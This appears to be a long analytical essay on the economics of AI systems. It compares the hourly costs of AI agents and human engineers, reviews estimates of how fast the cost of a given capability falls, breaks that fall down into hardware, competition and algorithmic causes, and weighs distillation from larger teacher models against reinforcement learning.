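Ord calculated the hourly cost of AI agents from a METR chart of time horizons against spending, dividing the cost by the length of the task. At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on its longest tasks. Models with longer horizons tended to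 have higher hourly costs, which Ord called "moderate evidence" that part of the progress came from unsustainable spending. The OpenAI figures were partly guesses based on the price of o1, and he warned that they might be several times too high.

In February 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that the cost of running an AI can rise for two reasons. The AI may be doing a larger job, for which a person would also charge more, or it may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same job. Only the second brings AI closer to being too expensive to use.

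Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour and a model does one-hour tasks for $6, or 5% of the human cost. If the next model does four-hour tasks for $24, it still costs 5% as much as the engineer, and this ratio could hold indefinitely as tasks get longer. If it instead needs $96 for a four-hour task, it costs 20% as much. Another fourfold increase in that share brings it to 80%, and one more makes the model more expensive than the engineer.

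Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 mostly involved a harmless kind of growth in inference, though he illustrated the idea with invented data. He also objected that METR's curves come from cutting agents off at various budgets, whereas an agent that knew its budget from the start might do much more with it. Ord accepted the distinction between harmless and problematic growth in inference, but noted that in METR's data the lowest cost per hour still seemed to be rising.

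Ord's calculation probably overstates the hourly cost. A model with a two-hour horizon also succeeds at some four-hour and eight-hour tasks, and these successes help raise its measured horizon. The budget has to cover these longer tasks, but Ord divides it by only two hours. The hourly cost of a typical two-hour task could be much lower. His calculation is therefore weak evidence that agents are becoming unaffordable, although he is asking the right question.

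### How small budgets could catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson make a case that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. They start from a scaling law for the best error a developer can reach with training compute C:

error = 1.7 + 1,070 / C^0.155

As in Hoffmann's formula, the constant is the error that remains however much compute is used, and the rest is the error due to limited compute. They then compare a leading developer with a "meek" one. Both begin with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Every year, better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer keeps spending $1,000, while the leader multiplies its budget by about 3.6 a year. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9 times a year and the leader's 14 times. The table shows the results.

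| Years from start | Leader's budget | Meek developer's penalty | Leader's penalty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $338 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then closes, even though the leader is spending vastly more. Once the leader has removed nearly all of its penalty, more money has almost nothing left to buy, while chips and algorithms keep improving for everyone. (No company could spend $114 trillion on a training run, but if the leader's budget stopped growing, the gap would close too.)

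The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.057 from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the gap would take about a decade to peak. The result also assumes that new algorithms reach every developer. Leading developers find new algorithms by spending heavily on experiments and keep many of them secret, so a meek developer would probably improve more slowly than the model assumes.

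A user who only wants to run models catches up much faster. Gundlach and colleagues take a fixed budget per token and assume, from past prices, that the largest model it can run grows ninefold a year. For compute-optimal models, that is equivalent to 81 times more training compute each year, so the user can soon run the best model available. But the leader has to train that model first, and the user benefits from that spending without paying for it.

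In data up to 2025, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The data were inconclusive for models of a fixed size, but if anything their gap with the best models was constant or widening. Sizes are known only for open-weight models, and size is a poor guide to training compute when developers overtrain or distill.

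The weakest step in the argument is from error to usefulness. In the table the gap shrinks after year three, but the meek developer's penalty goes from about twice the leader's to seven times. Whether the gap or the ratio matters more depends on the task. If one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 95%, they look similar on a one-step question. On a job with 50 steps, the first finishes without a mistake 61% of the time and the second 8%. In Gundlach and colleagues' own model, too, the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that take several correct answers in a row. They are also unsure whether their conclusions hold for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that aren't in human text.

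### What newer models have added

Two tests suggest that developers could not have achieved the past year's gains by running older models for longer. If so, more inference cannot replace better training.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported, while people could solve all the games. Claude Opus 4.8 later set a record of 1.5%, using more than $10,000 of compute, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, at a cost of about $26,000. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra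 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Mowshowitz reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

GPT-6 Astra cost about 2.6 times as much to run on this test as Opus 4.8. At the rate shown in the o1 chart, that much extra inference would add about 12 points, but the two models' scores differ by 61. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 35.2% and cost almost $50,000, nearly twice as much as at its highest reasoning setting.

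The same test also partly supports Ord. GPT-6 Astra would cost about $475 a game on the 55 games that Opus 4.8 played. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. By Greenblatt's measure, the first model to do well on these games cost more than 25 times as much as a person.

Some of the improvement came from changes to the test setup rather than from training. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. With similar changes, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and cost less than on the standard setup.

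A good setup can also make up for a smaller model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters to run on a single GPU. The system could write code and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. In nine hours it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. That score isn't comparable with standard ARC-AGI-3 scores because the games and tools were different. Renting one GPU for nine hours, however, costs tens of dollars at most.

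The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents match or beat a professional on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), where the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

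If the 2025 agent had a 2.5% chance of success on every project, it would have needed 21 independent attempts at each one to reach 41.3%. If its successes were concentrated in a few easy projects, as is likely, even 21 attempts would have raised its score very little. So running the 2025 agent more often could not have produced most of this gain.

None of this shows that larger training runs were responsible. Developers rarely publish the size of their models or the compute used to train them, and newer models also benefit from better data, reinforcement learning and tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say how much each contributed. Prices suggest that size was not the whole explanation, since a developer that had only made its models bigger would have had to charge more or accept a smaller margin.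 Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on its overall index and costs 20% less per token. GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

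## How far the cost of a given capability has fallen, and why

Between GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, the cost per task of reaching the same overall score fell nearly sevenfold. Researchers have measured many such falls since 2023, and their causes matter for whether training and inference compete. Better chips and software can give developers cheap models without training large ones first, but if the savings come from small models learning from large ones, they depend on the large training runs.

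### A thirteenfold fall each year

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026, for Epoch AI) measures the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The cheapest way to reach a score may be a new model or an old one set to reason less. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ leaves about 8% of the original cost).

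Roodman and Bye put the fall in cost at 50% to 52% a quarter for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) and 39% to 43% a quarter for game puzzles (7- to 10-fold a year). The cost of matching a score fell by 66% a quarter when a model had only just reached it, but by 32% a quarter two years later. If the decline slows evenly between those rates, a score that costs $1 a question when a model first reaches it costs about 3 cents after one year and 0.4 cents after two, so most of the saving comes in the first year.

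The main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A model released on January 31, 2025 scored 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a fall of about 725-fold. The average trend over the same period would have been a fall of about 47-fold, so this case is unusually steep.

Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but the date matches o3-mini. OpenAI released o3-mini on that day and o3 in April 2025. Zhu's price records, which can first list a new model a month after its launch, show o3-mini entering the market in February. If the 30 cents is what o3 cost, the fall took about 15 months.

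Costs don't always fall smoothly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. The lowest available cost falls only when someone offers a cheaper option, so it tends to stay flat and then drop suddenly. This is also a reason not to extrapolate a yearly rate from GPT-6.2 Sol's two-month gain.

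### Why other estimates differ

*The Price of Progress*, the MIT study that measured both costs, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. They then fitted this equation for each test:

log(cost of running the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

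The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. The term with b accounts for better models costing more, and c is the yearly change in the natural log of cost for models with equal scores. On GPQA Diamond, c was about −1.67, so the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

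The main estimate excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a customer who cared only about the test would not buy it. The table shows the remaining models.

| Test | Data points | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

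The programming result is too uncertain to show a fall, because its interval extends below 1, which allows for rising costs. The other two results are clearer, though a model whose price changed several times is counted several times, so there are fewer independent observations than data points. Adding back the removed models reduces the falls to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold.

An earlier study by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT give three reasons for their lower figures. First, Cottier's team compared prices per token, which leaves out the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Second, it included 2022 and 2023, when the market was new, while the MIT data run from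 April 2024 to November 2025. Third, the MIT study had almost ten times as many models per test. Cottier's team warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) measures the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. A model that charges 10 cents and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per correct answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite its estimates that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another. At the high end of recent estimates, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, used Artificial Analysis' cost per task and found that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as a year earlier.

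Zhu finds a much slower fall, about 40% a year per token, because Zhu estimates how the price of an average model of a given quality changes, whereas Epoch AI and MIT look for the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu also followed each model's list price from month to month, and those prices fell only about 7% a year. So customers have to switch models to get the large savings.

Almost all of the decline in Zhu's index came in months when new models appeared. February and September 2025 account for half of it. GPT-5 nano accounts for 43% of the September drop, and DeepSeek-R1 for 34% of the February one. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, though the data end around when GPT-5.6 Luna appeared. The timing matters for the argument about training because each new model took a training run, even if some of those runs were small.

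| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token of reaching a set score | 9- to 900-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a set level, year to August 2026 | about 30-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way of reaching a set score, since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a set score, 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Average list price per token at a set quality, 2025–2026 | about 1.7-fold |

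Roodman's estimate is the most useful for a user who needs a fixed level of ability and will change models to get it. Costs probably fall faster than that for the newest abilities and slower for old ones. Gundlach and colleagues see the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, where costs fell 31-fold a year for the best scores and 1.7-fold for the worst.

### The best models keep getting more expensive to use

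In the same MIT data, frontier running cost rose by 3- to 18-fold a year, which can happen even while the cost of a set score falls. To use made-up numbers, the cost of any given score could fall tenfold a year while each year's best model cost five times as much to run as the previous year's did when it was new.

| Score | Cost in year 0 | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 | $10 | $1 |
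| 70% | not possible | $500 | $50 |
| 85% | not possible | not possible | $2,500 |

A customer's $100 bill falls to $1 if a score of 50% is enough, but rises to $2,500 if they always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example in which the price of inference falls tenfold but one more point on a test takes 100 times as much inference, so setting a record costs ten times more than before.

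The rise is less certain than the fall, because the study's sample has only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests. One unusually expensive model can change the trend a lot. But a separate calculation supports the rise. On GPQA Diamond, among the models that offered the best score for their cost, scores improved only about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of running the test constant, so customers were paying more for much of the progress. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics and programming tests.

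Prices per token show a similar split. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models by price and finds that prices halved about every 1.1 years in the cheapest group and every 1.6 years in the middle group, with no clear trend in the expensive group. The fits are weak, and sorting by price distorts them. The expensive group includes only models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so when a company cuts its flagship's price to $5 or less, that model leaves the group instead of lowering its average.

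Du also compared 18 models' training costs with their prices. A model that cost ten times as much to train sold its tokens for about 2.7 times as much. This is close to the increase expected from model size alone, since ten times the compute gives a model about 3.2 times as large under compute-optimal training. With only 18 models, the match could be a coincidence, but it is some evidence that larger training runs raise the cost of inference when nothing else changes.

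### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall in cost into three factors that multiply together. They assume that chips of a given performance get 30% cheaper each year, which lets a provider do 1.43 times as much for the same money. To estimate the effect of competition, they compare all models with open-weight ones, whose prices should stay close to cost. They count the rest as algorithmic progress, a broad category that includes better training data, distillation, and better software for running models.

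| Cause | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Stronger competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The study attributes a little over threefold a year to algorithms on both tests, but the estimate is less certain than that agreement suggests. The 90% interval runs from about 1.5- to 7-fold on GPQA Diamond and is similar on the mathematics test. The study calls its estimate close to another team's measurement of energy efficiency, which improved 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. If that gain took two years, it is only about 1.8-fold a year. In an earlier post with prices from 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated 3- to 4-fold a year with one method and about 12-fold with another.

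The effects of competition and better algorithms are also hard to separate. The method treats any extra fall in price among closed models as shrinking profit margins. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have better algorithms than the developers of open-weight models and keep them secret, in which case some of the fall attributed to competition is technical progress. The post also found that prices for closed models fell suddenly around May 2024. Du dates a break in prices to the same month, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, a sixth of GPT-4's price, and DeepSeek offered a model at 14 cents. Du reads this as the start of a price war, which seems right, but the new models were probably also cheaper to run.

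Competition explains the early price of reasoning models better than running costs do. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered R1, a comparable reasoning model, for 55 cents. Running costs alone are unlikely to explain a 27-fold gap. Customers who switched saved a lot of money even though o1 itself had not become cheaper to run.

The hardware figure may be too low because it is based on arithmetic speed, and chips have improved faster in the memory and communication that inference depends on. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that gains in inference performance can be much larger than raw speed suggests. By the index they introduce, each unit of the world's compute could do about 1.8 times as much work for agents as a year earlier. If the same had been true in the years the MIT study covers, hardware would account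 for a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, and the threefold gain attributed to algorithms would drop to less than twofold. Du's calculation attributes almost none of the gain to hardware, but it counts everything it can't attribute, including lower profit margins, as technology.

So algorithms are probably the largest single cause, although the evidence would allow hardware to be about as important.

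### How an answer gets cheaper

The cost of an answer is roughly the product of three things:

cost ≈ tokens written × active parameters × cost per parameter for each token

A developer can lower any of them, and the savings multiply, so halving all three cuts the cost of an answer to an eighth. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues sort techniques by the last two. They consider the number of active parameters the most important factor in the price of a token, because both the arithmetic and the memory traffic grow with it.

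The simplest way to make a token cheaper is to get the same ability from fewer parameters. Developers do this by overtraining small models, distilling larger ones, and using cleaner training data. Du's price records give an idea of the combined effect. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does better on most benchmarks, cost $0.10 in February 2025. Some of that 300-fold fall came from hardware and competition, and prices alone aren't enough to work out how much came from smaller models.

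**Mixtures of experts.** A developer can also design a large model to use only some of its parameters for each token. Du's example has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, which cuts the arithmetic 18-fold. That overstates the gain, since a dense model of the same size would probably give better answers. The provider still has to keep the whole model in memory, because any token might need any expert. At one byte per parameter, it fills more than eight H100s.

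In the MIT data, mixtures of experts offered the best value among open-weight models at medium and high scores, while dense models were cheapest at low scores. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an expert needs a minimum size to be useful, so dividing a small model into experts doesn't help. They caution that the mixtures of experts in their sample tended to be newer and may have done better for other reasons.

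Part of the fall in cost comes from shorter reasoning. Between o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the number of tokens needed for the same FrontierMath score fell about 8.6-fold. The cost fell only threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, so shorter reasoning more than accounts for the saving. Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, also points out that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4 reason much more briefly than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

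Models can write less partly because they do more within each token. Denain notes that the amount of reasoning a model can do without writing anything down seems to be growing exponentially. But doing more within each token may take larger models, which would raise the cost per token while reducing the number of tokens needed.

**Low-precision arithmetic.** Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number during training. For inference they can round it to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and needs two H100s, but at 4 bits it takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on one. A chip can also read the parameters four times as fast at 4 bits, and reading speed often limits how fast the model generates text. Rounding makes the model slightly worse, and the loss grows as the numbers get shorter.

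**Speculative decoding.** Speculative decoding spreads one reading of the parameters over several tokens, so that the chip doesn't have to read them again for each. A small draft model quickly guesses the next few tokens, and the large model then checks all the guesses at once, which it can do because it is reading finished text. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, and supplies the next token itself. If it accepts each guess with probability p, then a draft of k guesses gives on average

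(1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p)

tokens for each reading of the large model's parameters. With four guesses and an 80% chance of accepting each, that is about 3.4 tokens instead of one. With the right rule for accepting guesses, the quality of the text doesn't suffer.

The technique increases the total amount of arithmetic, however. The large model processes five tokens for every 3.4 it keeps, which is about 1.5 times as much work per token kept, and the small model adds its own work. The technique therefore helps most when the chip's arithmetic units would otherwise be idle while data loads from memory. A provider that already keeps those units busy by serving many users at once gains much less.

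**Attention and memory.** A model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier text as it generates each token. If it recalculated everything each time, writing 1,000 tokens after a 1,000-token question would mean processing about 1.5 million tokens instead of 2,000. Providers avoid this by saving intermediate results, called keys and values, in a KV cache. They have done so for years, so the cache itself explains little of the recent fall in cost, but it takes up a lot of memory. If a model has 80 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value of 8,192 numbers each for every token, the cache takes about 2.6 megabytes per token at 16 bits per number. A conversation of 10,000 tokens then fills 26 gigabytes, about a third of the memory on an H100 GPU.

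Grouped-query attention shrinks the memory a conversation takes by having several parts of the attention mechanism share the same saved numbers. If eight parts share them, the conversation takes 3.3 gigabytes. Paged attention allocates memory in small blocks as an answer grows, so a provider doesn't reserve space for a long answer that the model never writes. With sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier text. All of these let a chip serve more users each time it reads the parameters, which lowers the cost per user.

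The table sorts the techniques by whether they depend on a larger model.

| Technique | What it reduces | Needs a larger model? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | parameters | yes, if the teacher is larger, which it often isn't |
| Cleaner training text written by a model | parameters | needs a capable model, preferably a large one |
| Overtraining | parameters | no |
| Mixture of experts | active parameters | no |
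| Shorter reasoning | tokens | no, though size may help |
| Low-precision arithmetic | memory and reading time | no |
| Speculative decoding | reading time | no, it needs a smaller one |
| Cheaper attention | memory and some arithmetic | no |

Most of the techniques don't need a larger model, but they may not account for most of the saving. Gundlach and colleagues don't break down their threefold yearly gain by technique. In the earlier post, the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little for high-quality models, which suggests that the gains there came mainly from needing fewer active parameters. Several of the other techniques also can't be repeated indefinitely. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts memory use fourfold, and going down to a single bit would cut it only fourfold again. For costs to keep falling by a factor of three or more each year, developers will probably need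 to keep getting existing abilities from smaller models, and a larger teacher model might help with that.

### Subsidies, leaked questions and the cost of checking

AI companies have lost a lot of money, so investors may be subsidizing the prices that all these studies measure. Subsidies could explain some cheap launches, but probably not most of the trend. A subsidy that covered a constant share of costs wouldn't affect the measured rate of decline, because prices would fall as fast as costs. To exaggerate the decline, the share would have to grow every year. If costs fell fivefold a year and prices fell 13-fold, the ratio of price to cost would shrink 2.6-fold a year, and a company that started by charging its full cost would be charging less than 6% of it after three years. That doesn't fit the 40% gross margin that Anthropic reportedly earned in 2025.

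A bigger problem is that developers may tune models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions may leak into the training data. A small new model can then match an old one's score without matching its ability. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten benchmarks that anchor the study's scale of quality. Six of the nine that could be tested showed a pattern consistent with leaked questions. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the measured improvement of new models and so lowered the estimated yearly fall in price. The estimate dropped from about 40% to 29% by Zhu's main method, and from about 59% to 32% by a method that ignores measurement error.

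Zhu's result is about average prices per token, so it can't be applied directly to Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, and Zhu's data on cost per task cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs. But Epoch AI's method may be even more exposed to contamination, since it always picks the cheapest model that passes, and a small model that has seen the questions is the kind it would tend to pick. Denain made a similar point about Epoch AI's 2025 price study, calling it unusually vulnerable to contamination. GPT-5.6 Luna's 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test that has been public for years, is probably the least reliable figure as a guide to ordinary work.

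Ordinary work also has costs that a test doesn't. Another reader of the same summary listed retries, the software around the model, and the person who approves the result, and expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. A small extension of the *Cost-of-Pass* formula shows why. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and the attempt succeeds with probability p, then the expected cost of one good result is

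(a + c) / p

If an attempt costs 10 cents, a person's check costs $5, and the model succeeds half the time, a good result costs $10.20 on average. Making inference 13 times cheaper lowers that only to $10.02, while raising the success rate to 90% at the original inference price lowers it to $5.67. When a computer can check the work almost for free, as with code that has good tests, inference is nearly the whole cost, so cheaper inference lowers the cost of a good result almost proportionally. When people have to check the work, a customer gains more from a more reliable model than from a cheaper one, and might reasonably pay for the most expensive model available.

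## Whether small capable models need a larger model first

Karpathy and Dean think smaller models need a larger model to teach them today's abilities. The obvious test is to train the same small model with and without a stronger teacher, using the same total compute each time.

Most published comparisons leave out some of the compute the teacher model uses, which goes to training the teacher and then to writing or grading the student's training material. A developer who has other uses for the teacher can leave its training out of the count. A developer who trains a student on answers from a rival's model spends nothing on the teacher beyond what the rival charges for those answers.

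### The same model with and without a teacher

DeepSeek published the best-known comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. It trained another, without reinforcement learning, on 800,000 worked answers that R1 had written.

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
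|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model did better on every test, and on AIME it closed almost four-fifths of the gap to R1. But the comparison leaves out the cost of R1, which has 671 billion parameters and went through its own reinforcement learning. So the table shows how much a developer gains from a strong teacher that already exists. (R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the student saves little arithmetic. It mainly saves memory, since it takes up about a twentieth of the space.)

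Researchers at Apple did count the teacher's cost. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and the students learned to match the teachers' probabilities. By the two rules of thumb, the total compute is

6 × student parameters × student's tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × student's tokens + 6 × teacher parameters × teacher's tokens

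The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for running the teacher over the student's text, and the third is for training the teacher. Suppose a developer trains a 2-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion tokens, using a 20-billion-parameter teacher trained on 400 billion tokens. The last column of the table shows how much text the student could have trained on without a teacher, using the same total compute.

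| What the developer pays for | FLOP per student | Equivalent ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10²² | 1 trillion tokens |
| Also running the teacher | 5.2 × 10²² | 4.3 trillion tokens |
| Also training the teacher, for one student | 1.0 × 10²³ | 8.3 trillion tokens |
| The same, but ten students share the teacher and its saved probabilities | 2.1 × 10²² | 1.7 trillion tokens |

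Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to their runs and used it to find the best split of compute in each case. When the developer trains a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gives lower error. When the teacher already exists or will teach many students, distillation gives lower error up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up. However, the study measured error on ordinary web text, so it provides little evidence about teachers that write worked solutions of a kind rarely found on the web.

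Experiments at Princeton support the same conclusion. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. The teachers had 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and had been trained on 10 to 300 billion tokens. Without a teacher, the student averaged 40.1% on 15 tests. Twenty-one of the teachers raised that average, including some that were smaller than the student and had been trained on less text. Even a teacher that differed from the student only in its random starting point improved the scores by 1.5%.

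The two best teachers improved the student by 4.3%. One was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 30 billion tokens, and the other was the student's own size but trained on 300 billion. Training the 8-billion-parameter teacher on 300 billion tokens made it a much better model, but reduced the student's gain to 2.8%. Busbridge and colleagues also found that, past some point, a better teacher is harder for the student to imitate, which they call the capacity gap.

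A gain of 4.3% takes the student to about 41.8%. Lu and Liu also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model without a teacher on 80 billion tokens, and it scored 41.9%. That run took 1.6 times the compute of the original run, while the run with the 8-billion-parameter teacher took about 5.4 times, counting the teacher's training. Their main comparison held the amount of text fixed, and it shows that a developer short of good text can get somewhat more out of what it has by using a teacher.

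One result favors using a teacher model when compute is matched. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a model design that feeds internal states back in as input, with a teacher supplying those states during training. At every size tested, it beat an ordinary model trained with the same compute on over 40% more tokens. The matched compute includes roughly one pass of the teacher over the text but not the teacher's own training, and the design differs from the models that developers sell.

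### A larger teacher against reinforcement learning

Predicting web text is only the first stage of training. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Salesforce, offers the best comparison for the later stages. It compares on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades each token of the student's own attempts, with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning.

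For each token the student writes, reinforcement learning takes 10 FLOP per student parameter: 2 to write the token, 2 to recompute its probability and 6 to update the model. Distillation adds 2 FLOP per teacher parameter. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, each token takes 81 billion FLOP, against 17 billion without the teacher. With the teacher, the student therefore has to learn nearly five times as much from each token to learn the same amount per FLOP.

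In tests of students with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and separately developed teachers with up to 32 billion, reinforcement learning on the student generally gave higher accuracy than learning from a teacher for the same compute. On a set of programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 46.4% accuracy after 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of reinforcement learning. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, it peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and with a 32-billion-parameter teacher, it peaked at 28.7% after 68.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

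Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better than a teacher even for mathematics problems the student couldn't solve. A teacher should help most there, because reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reinforce. They picked problems that the student failed 32 times out of 32 and a 4-billion-parameter teacher solved more than 60% of the time, and reinforcement learning still did better on new problems of the same kind. The one exception they found was when the student made one attempt at each question instead of eight. The outside teachers then beat reinforcement learning on mathematics, but had no advantage on programming or mixed subjects.

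The only kind of teacher that worked reliably was a copy of the student that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The table shows three ways of training the 4-billion-parameter model on contest mathematics.

| Training method | Best or matched accuracy | Compute (10¹⁸ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 33.9% | 10.1 |
| Distillation from a separate 8-billion-parameter model | 34.2% | 27.2 |
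| Distillation from its own reinforcement-trained copy | 33.9% | 0.2, after 10.1 to train the copy |

The last method is pointless for a single subject, because the developer already has the copy, but it can save compute when there are several. Training one specialist in mathematics and another in programming took 10.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and merging them took another 0.55 × 10¹⁸. The whole process used 42% less compute than a single model trained jointly on both subjects needed to reach its level. This saving is a good reason to use same-size specialists as teachers, as many developers did in 2026.

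These results are hard to reconcile with Alibaba's report that, for its small Qwen3 models, distillation from a larger one took a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons counted GPU hours or gave the two methods different numbers of attempts per question. But their own runs were tiny by commercial standards, and they tested only the plain version of on-policy distillation. DeepSeek's experiment also used the teacher differently, to generate worked answers, and R1 was far stronger than its student. Worked answers from a strong model seem to be an excellent way to start teaching a small one to reason. Once a computer can grade the student's attempts, using a large model to grade them as well is probably a poor use of compute.

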